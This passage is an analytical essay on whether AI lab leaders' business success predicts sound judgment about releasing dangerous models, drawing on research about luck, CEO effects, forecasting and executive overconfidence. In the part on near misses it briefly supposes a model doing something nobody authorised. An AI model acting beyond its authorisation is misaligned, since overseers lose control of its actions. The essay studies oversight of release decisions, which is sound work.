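Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release takes risk judgment, which is a different skill from business skill. The two may well be somewhat correlated. If their correlation is p (a number between −1 and 1), the best estimate is that a leader whose results are x standard deviations above average is p × √r × x standard deviations above average in risk judgment.

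With r = 0.25, p = 0.3 and x = 3, the answer is 0.3 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.45. A leader whose results only 1 executive in 740 can match therefore probably judges risk better than about two thirds of executives. This estimate is very uncertain, and there is roughly a one in three chance that the leader is below average at judging risk.

Other values of r and p give the following estimates for the same leader, in standard deviations above or below average.

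| | p = −0.2 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.05 (nearly all luck) | −0.13 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| r = 0.25 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| r = 1 (no luck) | −0.60 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

With p at 0.3, a leader whose success owed nothing to luck would still be only 0.9 standard deviations above average in risk judgment. Whether a leader's skill carries over to judging risk matters at least as much as whether they earned their success, which is often the focus of arguments about lab leaders.

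Nobody has measured p, so 0.3 is only an illustration. The true value could be higher, because intelligence and skill at hiring help with most decisions, including decisions about danger. But founding a company rewards people who persist when others tell them to stop, and people who dwell on what could go wrong may never found one. If that selection is strong enough, p could even be negative.

The formula also assumes that the relationships are linear, even at the extremes, where there are few people to check them against. It assumes that luck is unrelated to skill, that the leader's judgment hasn't changed since the successes, and that success is connected to risk judgment only through business skill. The last assumption seems the most likely to be wrong. If a founder got ahead by taking chances that more careful competitors refused, the success is a bad sign about the founder's risk judgment,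 however skilled they are at business.

"Average" here means the average executive. A leader who judges the danger of a new model better than most executives may still judge it worse than a typical specialist in that danger.

A short, noisy record on the task itself can be as informative as a historic record on a different task, because it avoids the problem of transfer (p is 1). Suppose some of a safety reviewer's risk estimates have been scored, the results were 1.5 standard deviations better than average, and luck accounts for 90% of the variation in such scores. The formula gives √0.1 × 1.5, or about 0.47, slightly more than for the celebrated executive.

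Experiments with forecasters support the same conclusion. For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts, along with students and online workers, to predict how hard people would work at a simple online task under 15 different incentives and appeals. *SSC Journal Club*, a Slate Star Codex blog post about the results, points out that a little evidence of forecasting ability made expert status irrelevant, since non-experts who did well on the first half of the predictions did as well as the experts on the second half.

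Skill may not carry over even between closely related tasks. In *Tips From the Top*, a series of studies with 8,693 participants, people played a game after receiving advice from earlier players. The best players' advice helped no more than anyone else's, though they gave more of it and recipients believed it had helped more. Playing a game and advising others on it are surely more alike than running a company and judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

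### When extreme success is a weak or bad sign

In the calculations so far, a better record has always raised the estimate of the skill behind it, even where it lowered the estimate of risk judgment. But some better records don't raise even the estimate of skill, most clearly in forecasting. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) uses a mathematical model of forecasting to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment.

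Suppose 10 in every 1,000 new products become big hits. An early sign of success, such as a queue outside a shop, appears for 8 of those 10 but also for 99 of the 990 others. A careful forecaster knows that only 8 of the 107 products with a queue will become hits, so she never predicts one, and she is wrong 10 times in 1,000. An excitable forecaster predicts a hit whenever he sees a queue, so he makes 101 mistakes, 2 missed hits and 99 false alarms. But he has correctly predicted 8 hits and she has predicted none, so an observer who remembers only correctly predicted hits will hire him, even though he is wrong about ten times as often.

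Excitable forecasters give too much weight to a vivid sign and too little to the base rate, which is how often hits occur. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang saying that forecasters who "overreact to signals" are more likely to make extreme calls. They are therefore also more likely to make extreme calls that come true.

*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes two laboratory experiments by Denrell and Fang and their study of professional economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation, published in The Wall Street Journal. The economist who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual events, six, had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. The most accurate forecasters stayed closest to the consensus. In the laboratory,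 too, people whose wild bets succeeded were on average the worst predictors.

The economist Sung Won Sohn made the most accurate forecast in the last period of the data, correctly predicting high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

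Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes a survey that covered only three years, and Denrell claims more than the data support when he says that a successful bold prediction doesn't signal competence "at all". He does consider the election analyst Nate Silver a good predictor, but not because Silver was bold. In 2012 Silver's predictions were much like many others' but more precise, and he got all 50 states right. An observer should look at every prediction someone made, not only the memorable ones.

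Counting all mistakes equally would also be a poor way to choose an investor, since a venture capitalist might back 99 failures to catch 8 hits. The founders whom Goshen and Hamdani defend make the same kind of bet. So did the founders who started companies to build human-level AI in 2010 or 2015, and they deserve credit for being right. But the habit of trusting one's own reading of exciting evidence, though profitable for an investor, is dangerous in someone who must decide whether a promising new safeguard will hold.

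Extreme success can also mislead when luck matters more in some places than in others. In *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability* (2012), Denrell and Chengwei Liu modelled a case where early success makes later success easier, and this rich-get-richer effect is stronger for some people than for others. Denrell explains on his website that the very highest performance then indicates a strong rich-get-richer effect rather than exceptional skill.

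A simpler version has two markets of equal size. Skill has a standard deviation of one unit in both, but luck has a standard deviation of half a unit in the steady market and three units in the wild one. Someone whose results are 2 units above average could easily have come from either market, and if we don't know which, the best estimate of their skill is about 0.78 units above average. Someone whose results are 6 units above average almost certainly came from the wild market, because luck varies too little in the steady one to make such a result likely. The best estimate of their skill is only 0.6 units above average, so the person with the bigger success is, on average, less skilled.

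Pop music seems to work in a similar way. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) reports Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked between 40th and 45th place on average. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects for their next single.

The pattern isn't universal. *A normative theory of luck* also modeled academic papers, where one can compare citations with what other academics think of a paper's impact, and found the dip in the middle of the range. Moderately successful papers could be worse than slightly less successful ones, but the most successful were still the best. And if an observer knows that a leader came from a wild market, more success always indicates somewhat more skill, though only weakly. The AI industry is plainly such a market, so a leader who has built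 a trillion-dollar company in it is probably more skilled than one who has built a ten-billion-dollar company, but by far less than the hundredfold difference in value suggests.

### Successes that help to cause later successes

A lab leader's successes usually aren't independent, because each one brings money, staff and a reputation that make the next easier. This weakens the argument, often made by admirers, that one success might be luck but several in a row can't be.

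*Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) gives an example in which half of all leaders are high-quality and half are low-quality. High-quality leaders succeed on their first attempt 60% of the time, and low-quality leaders 40%. An observer who sees a leader succeed on the first attempt should therefore raise the probability that the leader is high-quality from 50% to 60%.

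Because success brings resources, high-quality leaders who have succeeded once do so again 70% of the time, and low-quality leaders 59.5% of the time. Out of 1,000 leaders, half of each quality, 500 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 210 high-quality leaders and 500 × 0.4 × 0.595 = 119 low-quality leaders succeed twice. The probability that a leader with two successes is of high quality is therefore 210/329, or 63.8%, less than four percentage points higher than after one success. If the first success had brought no resources and the success rates had stayed at 60% and 40%, the probability after two successes would have been 69%.

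In the same example, success after a failure can be stronger evidence of a leader's quality than two successes. Suppose failure drains a leader's resources, so that after failing once, high-quality leaders succeed half the time and low-quality leaders only 5% of the time. A leader who fails and then succeeds has an 87% chance of being high-quality.

The conclusion depends on who benefits most from resources. If only the most capable leaders can make use of them, so that 90% of high-quality leaders but only 50% of low-quality ones succeed the second time, two successes raise the probability that a leader is high-quality to 0.73. An underdog also can't be more impressive than a repeated winner if failure does a leader no harm. Altman's return to OpenAI days after his dismissal wasn't an impressive comeback in this sense, because he had kept the support of the employees and investors he depended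 on.

Denrell and colleagues found the effect in two sets of data. Of the Canadian players in the National Hockey League, 92.5% had played in the country's junior league. Those who reached the NHL without that help scored more points and earned more. This could be partly because early rejection spurred them on, but that explanation can't apply to songs. In an experiment called Music Lab, about 700 people in each of eight separate online "worlds" chose among the same 48 songs and could see which had already become popular. Another group chose without that information, which gave a rough measure of each song's quality. Among songs that ended up equally popular, those that had been popular early on tended to be worse.

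Music Lab also provides a rare measurement of r, because it measured songs' quality separately from their popularity. Final popularity accounted for 31% of the variation in quality, a little above the 0.25 in the executive example.

Frontier AI companies fit the rich-get-richer pattern. A popular model attracts investment, computing power and researchers, and a company with all of these can build another popular model even under fairly ordinary leadership. Resources don't guarantee success, since some lavishly funded AI projects have disappointed, so a series of good models is some evidence of a leader's ability. But each success makes the next one easier, so treating every model as separate proof of that ability counts much of the same evidence several times.

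### How much chief executives affect company performance

Researchers have tried for half a century to measure how much of a company's performance comes from its chief executive. They usually take thousands of yearly figures for return on assets, a company's profit relative to what it owns, and estimate how much of the variation is associated with the calendar year, the industry, the company and finally the chief executive. Estimates of the chief executive's share are often near 15%.

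Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that this method of estimating how much chief executives affect profits mistakes some luck for their influence. When he replaced the real profits with random numbers, which can't depend on who is in charge, the method still attributed 13.3% of their variation to chief executives, compared with 17.7% for the real profits. Most chief executives serve only a few years, so some get a run of high random numbers and look talented. Fitza concluded that the part of the effect clearly distinguishable from chance was between 3.9% and 5.0% of the variation in profits.

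Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, rebuilt his sample with 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies and got similar raw figures. But they pointed out that adding thousands of explanatory variables improves a model's fit even when the variables explain nothing. After the standard correction, the chief executive's share was 13.0% for the real profits and zero for the random ones. When they used multilevel modelling, which accounts for chief executives being grouped within companies and companies within industries, the shares were about 22% and 0.1%.

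Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that, under more realistic assumptions about chance, CEOs' effect on company performance is "almost indistinguishable" from luck, whatever the method. The effects of luck often last. A company that happens to win a huge contract may have high profits for five years, and a statistical model can easily attribute them to whoever was running it at the time.

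Later studies have mostly gone against Fitza's claim that the CEO effect is nearly all chance. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, found both this claim and its opposite unwarranted. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The "CEO in context" technique revisited*, used a larger sample to repeat a study that had used another method, and broadly confirmed its finding of a large effect. Quigley and Graffin seem to be right about the random numbers, since a good method shouldn't find talent in them, but Fitza's point about lasting luck is harder to answer.

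If we use the two sides' figures as rough values of r, with p at 0.3 and x at 3, Fitza's 5% gives a lab leader an advantage in risk judgment of 0.20 standard deviations, and Quigley and Graffin's 22% gives 0.42. The percentages are shares of the variation in a single year's profits, though, and a long record is more reliable than one year. If luck were independent from year to year, ten years would raise a reliability of 0.05 to about 0.34 and one of 0.22 to about 0.74, but the gain is smaller if luck persists.

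Illness avoids some of these problems by creating a natural experiment, in which an event outside anyone's control helps separate cause from coincidence. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) looked at what happened to companies when the chief executive went into hospital. According to a summary by their colleagues at the business school INSEAD (2020), the data covered nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish companies, and a stay of five to seven days cut profitability by 7% in that year. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. The damage from a chief executive's stay was greater at growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled people, and both descriptions fit frontier AI companies.

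The Danish study is good evidence that chief executives matter, but it doesn't show that successful ones are better than others. Even a mediocre leader's absence can hurt a company if nobody else has the authority to make decisions.

A company also needs a long time to prove that it is more than lucky. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky*, written with a University of Texas researcher, examined more than 25,000 companies over 45 years and found fewer than 350 whose performance was distinguishable from chance. A company typically needed at least ten years in the top tenth to qualify. The test is strict, and many companies that fail it are no doubt well run. Still, Anthropic began only in 2021, and OpenAI had no mass-market product until ChatGPT in late 2022.

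### Track records that do predict

An entrepreneur's past success is some evidence of future success. In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship*, Paul Gompers and colleagues (2010) studied venture-backed founders and counted a venture as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before succeeded about 30% of the time in their next venture, compared with roughly 20% for first-time founders and for those who had previously failed.

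Raising the odds of success by half is a large advantage for an investor, but about 70% of previously successful founders still failed to repeat their success. Gompers and colleagues traced part of the advantage to a talent for choosing the right industry at the right time. They thought another part came from reputation, since suppliers and customers commit more readily to a founder they expect to succeed. Neither market timing nor reputation would help anyone judge the danger of an AI model.

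Forecasting tournaments provide much stronger evidence that a record can reveal judgment. In 2011 a US intelligence research agency began a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events, such as a war breaking out by a certain date. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead the most successful research team. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast for an event that occurred lost 0.01 points, and a 20% forecast lost 0.64.

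After the first year the team picked out the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters. They kept their lead in the second year, when most would have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) puts the correlation between forecasters' scores in successive years at about 0.65, and reports that around 70% of superforecasters kept that rank from one year to the next. These figures somewhat overstate individual skill, because the team had put superforecasters in elite groups, and teamwork itself improves accuracy. Even so, this is far more persistence than anyone has found among founders.

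Daniel Kahneman spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose snap judgments were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop reliable intuition only when their environment is regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and when they have long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A nurse on a ward for premature babies sees hundreds of infants and soon finds out which ones had an infection. A stock picker also gets plenty of feedback, but share prices are too irregular to learn much from.

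The tournaments met the second condition by design, with many questions, exact scores and answers within months. They only partly met the first, which may be why the best forecasters relied more on careful estimates than on intuition. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events several years away.

Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who are expert at only some of the tasks in their job and often can't tell which. Lab leaders are probably in this position. They get quick, clear feedback on what customers will buy, and reasonably good feedback on how long a training run will take or whether testers can break a safeguard in a week. They get almost none on whether a released model will cause a catastrophe. A leader may feel equally sure of their judgment on all of these questions, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to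 whether a judgment is sound.

### What a run without disaster proves

Lab leaders can also point to the absence of disasters. A company that has released twenty powerful models without causing a catastrophe seems to have a good record of judging risk, which is at least the relevant task.

However, twenty releases is a small sample. If each release had a 14% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all twenty safely would be 0.86^20, or about 5%. Statisticians usually reject a possibility only when the evidence would be less likely than that, so at the customary 95% confidence level, twenty safe releases are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14% per release. Dividing three by the number of safe trials gives a quick estimate of this limit, in this case 15%.

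The safe releases alone can't rule out a rate of 14%, though the true rate may be much lower. Anyone who believes it is must have other reasons, such as tests of the model or knowledge of how the safeguards work. Establishing a rate below 1 in 100 from safe releases alone would take 299 of them in a row, and establishing one below 1 in 1,000 would take nearly 3,000.

Safe releases are equally weak evidence of whether a leader is the careless one from the earlier example (a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe per release) or the careful one (1 in 1,000). After twenty safe releases, an observer who started with even odds should put the chance that the leader is the careful one at only about 55%.

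Both calculations assume that every release carries the same risk, but each new model is usually more capable than the last. An engineer who has seen twenty cars cross a bridge safely still knows little about whether it can hold a loaded lorry. Early models may have been incapable of causing a catastrophe, whatever anyone decided about them.

Smaller failures are more informative because there are more of them. A company could record every time a safeguard broke, a tester found a dangerous ability that staff had missed, or a model did something nobody had authorised. This record might distinguish a careful leader from a careless one within a year or two. But it helps only if people treat these events as warnings, and experiments suggest that near misses often reassure people instead.

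### What would settle the question

The correlation between leaders' business success and their skill at forecasting safety problems is unknown, and too few people run frontier AI companies to estimate it precisely from them alone. With ten leaders, a measured correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8. With 200 executives, the range would narrow to between about 0.17 and 0.42. Researchers would have to recruit the executives from industries such as aviation, drug development and chemicals, score their forecasts of accidents and other safety problems, and compare the scores with their business results. This would be expensive but not especially difficult. Some doubt would remain about whether AI is similar enough to those industries for the results to apply.

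A more direct test would skip p and score the lab leaders' own risk judgments. Before each release, the chief executive would write down probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as outside testers getting past the main safeguard within 30 days, or the company having to restrict the model within six months. The safety team and some outside reviewers would separately estimate the same probabilities, and someone independent would keep all the estimates sealed until the outcomes were known. With twenty or thirty events for each release, a few releases would produce a record long enough to learn from.

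The chief executive's score should then be compared with the score of the other people's average estimate. This is a demanding standard, since the experts' average forecast in DellaVigna and Pope's study beat 96% of the individual experts. A leader who regularly beat the average of well-informed colleagues would have a claim to deference that revenue can't provide. If the average were more accurate, the company would have good reason not to let one person's judgment decide a release.

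The sealed answers would also show whether the leader and the reviewers had missed the same things. If they had, the company would need different reviewers.

Good scores on such questions would not show how well a leader judges catastrophic risks, because most of the questions would concern safeguards and minor incidents. A leader can be accurate about those and badly wrong about a catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to measure that accuracy directly.

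## Whether success makes executives overconfident

The formula that linked a leader's record to their risk judgment assumed that success had not changed that judgment. People who distrust powerful founders often suspect that it did, through hubris, which is overconfidence that grows out of success, praise and power. Overconfidence means overestimating one's chances or abilities, or being surer of one's estimates than their accuracy warrants.

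The most successful executives could be unusually overconfident even if success had no effect on their confidence. The finance scholars Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor argued in 2008 that overconfident managers take large risks, so they tend either to reach the top or to lose their jobs, while other managers end up in the middle. Suppose 1 manager in 10 is overconfident, and the overconfident managers' results have the same average as everyone else's but twice the standard deviation. An ordinary manager has a 1 in 740 chance of finishing at least three standard deviations above average. An overconfident manager has about a 1 in 15 chance of doing as well, because the same result is only 1.5 standard deviations above average for that group. About 85% of the managers who did that well would then be overconfident.

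If success only selects people who are already overconfident, a board can assess a leader at the start and expect the assessment to hold, but if success makes people overconfident, the board has to keep checking.

### How researchers measure overconfidence

Few chief executives will take a psychological test, so researchers look at what they do with their own money. Companies often pay executives partly in stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years. An outside investor would normally wait before using such an option, since the shares might rise further. A chief executive has more reason to cash in early, because they can't sell the option or legally bet against their own company's shares, and their pay and reputation already depend on the company.

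*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) classified chief executives as overconfident if they had ever kept an option into its final year when the shares were worth at least 40% more than the exercise price. In the typical case the shares were worth 253% more, so these executives were risking a lot of money on one company.

Executives who exercised their stock options late did not, on average, gain by waiting, as they should have if they knew something that investors didn't. The typical late exerciser would have done slightly better by cashing in a year earlier and buying a stock index fund, although the difference was too small to rule out chance. Some did gain, and inside knowledge remains a plausible explanation for those cases.

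Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020) list other innocent reasons for waiting to exercise options in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* An executive may want to postpone a tax bill, may have found a way to hedge, or may work for a board that forbids selling. To see what kind of person the option measure identifies, they used a consulting firm's assessments of more than 2,600 candidates for management jobs, based on four-hour interviews. Sixty-seven of the candidates later ran public companies, and nine of those held their options late. The nine had scored lower than the others on listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill and general ability. This fits the usual picture of an overconfident person, but the sample is very small, and the interviewers never rated overconfidence itself.

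A second measure comes from the business press. Malmendier and Tate counted articles that called a chief executive "confident" or "optimistic" and compared them with articles that used words such as "cautious", "steady" or "frugal". This captures how an executive comes across, which may be a performance. In 55% of the "confident" articles, the executive was the one expressing the confidence. An executive who is optimistic because the company has good prospects would also count as overconfident. Journalists often call a leader overconfident after a deal has failed, so Malmendier and Tate used only coverage from before an executive's first acquisition.

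The press measure and the option measure have a correlation of only 0.1, so each accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. Malmendier and Tate reasonably reply that both are noisy signs of something nobody can observe directly. Still, two studies of "overconfident" executives may be about largely different people if they use different measures.

Forecasts provide a more direct test. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked American finance chiefs every quarter between 2001 and 2011 to predict the stock market's return over the next year. They also asked for a low figure that the return had only a 1 in 10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had only a 1 in 10 chance of rising above. The return should have landed between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so only 36% of the time, and only 59% even in the calmest quarters.

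This method avoids the problem of inside knowledge, because a finance chief has no secret information about the whole market. It also separates optimism (expecting too good a result) from overprecision (giving too narrow a range). A later paper by Graham, Harvey, Payne and two colleagues found that finance chiefs' central forecasts were about right on average, but their ranges were much too narrow.

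Overprecision is especially dangerous when someone has to judge rare events. The average range in the survey was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the equivalent range in the market's history was 42.2 points. If returns follow a bell curve, a finance chief with the average range would put the chance of a year 20 points worse than expected at about 1 in 5,000, while the historical range implies about 1 in 9. A leader who correctly predicts the most likely outcome can still underestimate the chance of a bad surprise by a factor of several hundred.

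The survey's response rate was low, usually 5% to 8%. Ben-David and colleagues collected more than 13,300 forecasts, but all of them were for the same market over a period of about ten years that included the 2008 crash. A Japanese study they cite, based on 50 years of surveys, found similar overprecision among chief executives, so one bad decade is less likely to explain the result.

### What overconfident executives do

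Most research on the consequences of overconfidence concerns acquisitions. Buying another company is a large decision with a known date, and the buyer's share price shows within days what investors think of it.

Malmendier and Tate followed 394 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. Executives who held stock options until close to their expiry date made at least one acquisition in about 16% of their years in charge, compared with about 11% for other executives, a 65% increase in the odds. At Colgate-Palmolive, for example, Keith Crane never held an option that long and bought no companies in the four years the data cover. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some that long and made four acquisitions in eleven years.

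Investors also liked these executives' deals less. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell by 0.90% relative to the market when the chief executive was a late exerciser, and by 0.12% otherwise. Shareholders of the late exercisers' companies lost an average of $7.7 million more per bid. The press measure gave a similar result for the number of deals. Executives whom journalists had described as confident had 1.8 times the odds of making a first acquisition, or 2.5 times after adjustment for age, education and job titles.

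The best explanation for both the late exercise of options and the acquisitions is that these executives overrated what they could achieve, in their own companies and in the ones they were buying. A taste for risk could also explain both, but it doesn't explain why the late exercisers tended to prefer paying for deals in cash. An executive who simply likes risk should be happy to pay in shares, but the late exercisers apparently thought their own shares were undervalued.

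Malmendier and Tate stress that overconfident executives believe they are serving their shareholders. Tying more of their pay to the share price is therefore unlikely to help, since they already think their deals will raise it. Incentives to avoid a danger are similarly unlikely to work on a leader who sincerely underestimates it.

In a study of 3,690 merger and acquisition announcements, overconfident chief executives were also less likely than others to delegate, and they adjusted less when the task or the company gave them reason to (NC State, 2026). A leader like this might be slow to involve a safety team in the cases where its knowledge mattered most.

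### Praise, awards and earlier successes

None of these results shows that success causes overconfidence. The best-known early attempt to connect the two is Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick's *Explaining the Premiums Paid for Large Acquisitions* (1997), which examined how far the price exceeded the target's market value in 106 large deals. This premium was higher when the buyer had recently performed well and when the press had praised its chief executive. It was also higher when the chief executive earned far more than the next-best-paid executive, which Hayward and Hambrick took as a sign of self-importance.

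Hayward and Hambrick found that the buyers' shareholders lost on average, and lost more where the signs of hubris were stronger and the premiums higher. This counts against the explanation that thriving companies pay more because they can make better use of what they buy, since their shareholders should then do well from the deals.

Awards offer a sharper test because they arrive on a known date. *Superstar CEOs* (2009), Malmendier and Tate's summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that after chief executives won prestigious awards from business magazines and similar bodies, their pay rose and they spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. Their own companies performed worse and became more likely to massage reported earnings. The full paper estimates that these companies' shares did between 15% and 26% worse over three years than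 those of comparable companies.

Magazines tend to honour people after a good run, so regression to the mean would make many winners do worse afterwards even if the prize had no effect. Malmendier and Tate therefore matched each winner with a chief executive who hadn't won but had been about as likely to, judging by company size, recent returns and other characteristics. If both companies had just beaten the market by 30%, luck should have contributed about equally to both results, so losing it wouldn't explain a larger decline by the winner.

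Matching can only account for characteristics that researchers can record. If magazines prefer flamboyant leaders whose results owe more to luck, the winners' performance would fall further than their matches' even if the award had not changed them. Malmendier and Tate concede that something like charisma could be linked to both press attention and volatile results, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse*.

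Even if prizes cause the decline, overconfidence may not be the reason. A chief executive who is writing a book has less time to run the company. The decline didn't occur at companies whose shareholders had strong rights, and Malmendier and Tate conclude that boards should monitor chief executives more closely after they win. That advice makes sense whether the winner has become overconfident or distracted.

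*Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* (Billett and Qian, 2008) followed individual chief executives through a series of acquisitions. Investors reacted neutrally to first deals and negatively to later ones. Executives whose earlier deals had gone well were more likely to buy again, but their later deals still lost value. They also bought more of their own company's stock before later deals than before first ones, so they seem to have believed the later deals would succeed.

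Billett and Qian blame self-attribution, the habit of crediting good results to one's own ability and bad ones to circumstances. Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance* reports their conclusion that overconfident chief executives are made rather than born. Regression to the mean can't easily explain why successful buyers' later deals did worse than an average first deal, since it would only pull their results back to that average. Executives may simply buy the best target first and have worse ones left. But their extra purchases of their own companies' stock count against this, because someone who knew that only poor targets remained would have little reason to invest more.

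Ben-David and colleagues cite a study of professional stock market forecasters in Germany, who became more overconfident after their forecasts had succeeded. This study comes closest to showing that success changes confidence, and its researchers measured confidence directly instead of inferring it from takeovers. Together with the work on acquisitions, it makes it likely that success raises at least some people's confidence faster than their accuracy. The size of the effect is unclear, and nobody seems to have measured it for judgments about safety.

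### Founders and hired executives

*Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* notes that chief executives as a group are more optimistic and less averse to risk than the general public. This appears to be even more true of founders. In *Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident than Professional CEOs?* (2017), Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen compared founders with hired chief executives at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American firms.

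Using several measures of overconfidence helps because each has different faults. Founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and in conference calls with investors, though that might be salesmanship. They held on to their stock options in a way that suggested they thought their companies were undervalued, though that might reflect attachment to the company. They were also more likely to issue earnings forecasts that turned out too high, which is harder to explain as salesmanship or attachment because a founder who keeps missing forecasts looks bad.

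The difference probably existed before these founders were successful. Most new companies fail, so people who start one tend to have an unusually high opinion of their chances. *Biased interpretation of performance feedback* (Schumacher, Keck and Tang, 2020) points out that founders' overconfidence lasted long after their companies had gone public, and that overconfident people keep founding businesses after repeated failures. It treats overconfidence as a trait that changes slowly. This may be consistent with Billett and Qian's findings, because a founder may start out overconfident and then have few reasons for doubt during a decade of success.

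These findings are averages, and the groups overlap, so they can't show that Sam Altman or Demis Hassabis is overconfident. They are still a reason to check a founder's forecasts.

### Lucky escapes and bad news

Success may also mislead people about how safe they are. For *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, including students and people who worked for NASA, to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission. Every participant read about the same decisions by the manager, but depending on the version, the mission succeeded, failed, or had a serious problem that the craft survived because of its lucky position.

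Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. The lucky manager had made the same mistakes as the one who failed, so anyone judging the quality of their decisions should have rated the two alike, but participants judged them by the outcome.

Dillon and Tinsley then put people in charge of a vehicle on Mars. A storm was coming, and everyone received the same odds that driving through it would wreck the vehicle. Some also learned that the vehicle had come through similar storms unharmed. Those people were far more likely to drive on. They seem to have felt safer, although the earlier escapes hadn't changed the odds.

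Outside experiments, managers don't know the true odds, so a safe outcome is weak evidence that the risk is low. People appear to treat it as much stronger evidence than it is, and the error can build up. OceanGate had completed dives to the *Titanic* before its submersible imploded in 2023.

Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people relax when others describe a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but take more precautions when others describe it as a disaster that almost happened. When an AI company finds a broken safeguard before anyone has abused it, recording that only luck prevented harm is therefore probably a safer habit than recording that no harm occurred.

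Schumacher and colleagues show how an overconfident leader can discount even a clear failure, which should be harder to misread than a near miss. In their model, a company's result is the sum of the leader's ability and outside conditions, and the leader wants to reach a target, here 6. A leader who judges her ability accurately expects a result of 6. An overconfident leader running an identical company overrates her ability and expects 8. Both companies get a result of 2. Each leader then revises her expectation, giving a weight of five sevenths to her earlier expectation and two sevenths to the new result. The accurate leader now expects about 4.9 and sees that something must change. The overconfident leader expects about 6.3, which is still above the target, so she carries on as before.

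Schumacher and colleagues studied American manufacturers between 1992 and 2014, measuring risk taking by investment spending and long-term debt. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they assessed overconfidence from each chief executive's first three years and risk taking from the years after. When results were disappointing, most leaders took more risk to catch up, but the overconfident ones increased it less. So overconfident leaders don't always take more risk than others, but they do respond less to bad news.

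The pattern reversed close to bankruptcy. Most leaders cut risk to keep the company alive, but overconfident ones, who thought bankruptcy was further away than it was, cut it less. *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits* (Kowalzick, 2023) similarly predicts that overconfident leaders will misread a company's decline, especially if they also chair its board. The worst mistakes in AI would also happen near a threshold, one that nobody can see clearly. But this evidence may not apply directly to AI, because these leaders were misjudging the danger to their own companies, and a danger to the public may not show up in a company's accounts at all.

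Not every confident leader behaves like this. *I Did It My Way*, a study of 106 American chief executives described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘My way’?* (2022), distinguishes an inflated self-image from a high but realistic one. Leaders with realistic confidence took risks selectively, depending on how competitive and stable their markets were. The lead researcher, Christian Resick, says the "tell-tale sign" of overconfidence is that a leader starts to disregard feedback. This sign is more useful to a board than swagger because it can show up in a record of warnings and responses.

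### When overconfidence pays

Overconfidence may also have benefits, which would help explain why companies keep hiring overconfident executives. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh used both the option measure and the press measure. They found that between 1993 and 2003, companies with overconfident chief executives invested more in innovation and obtained more patents, which other inventors cited more often. These companies also produced more innovation for each dollar they spent on research, but their share prices were more volatile.

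The advantage in innovation appeared only in innovative industries. Fast-moving technologies offer more good gambles that a careful leader would pass up than slower businesses do. Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe (2011) also found more heavily cited patents under overconfident chief executives, especially where competition was strong. In their model, these leaders innovate more because they underestimate the probability of failure. Frontier AI is highly innovative and competitive, so an overconfident leader probably helps an AI company innovate.

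Some evidence suggests that overconfidence can help even in acquisitions. *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) looks at acquisition waves, periods when many companies in an industry are buying at once. Overconfident chief executives moved earlier in a wave and earned higher returns, because the best targets were still available. Those with experience of large, related acquisitions moved even faster and did better as a result. This partly contradicts Billett and Qian, because experience helped here. Speed may matter more than careful valuation during a wave.

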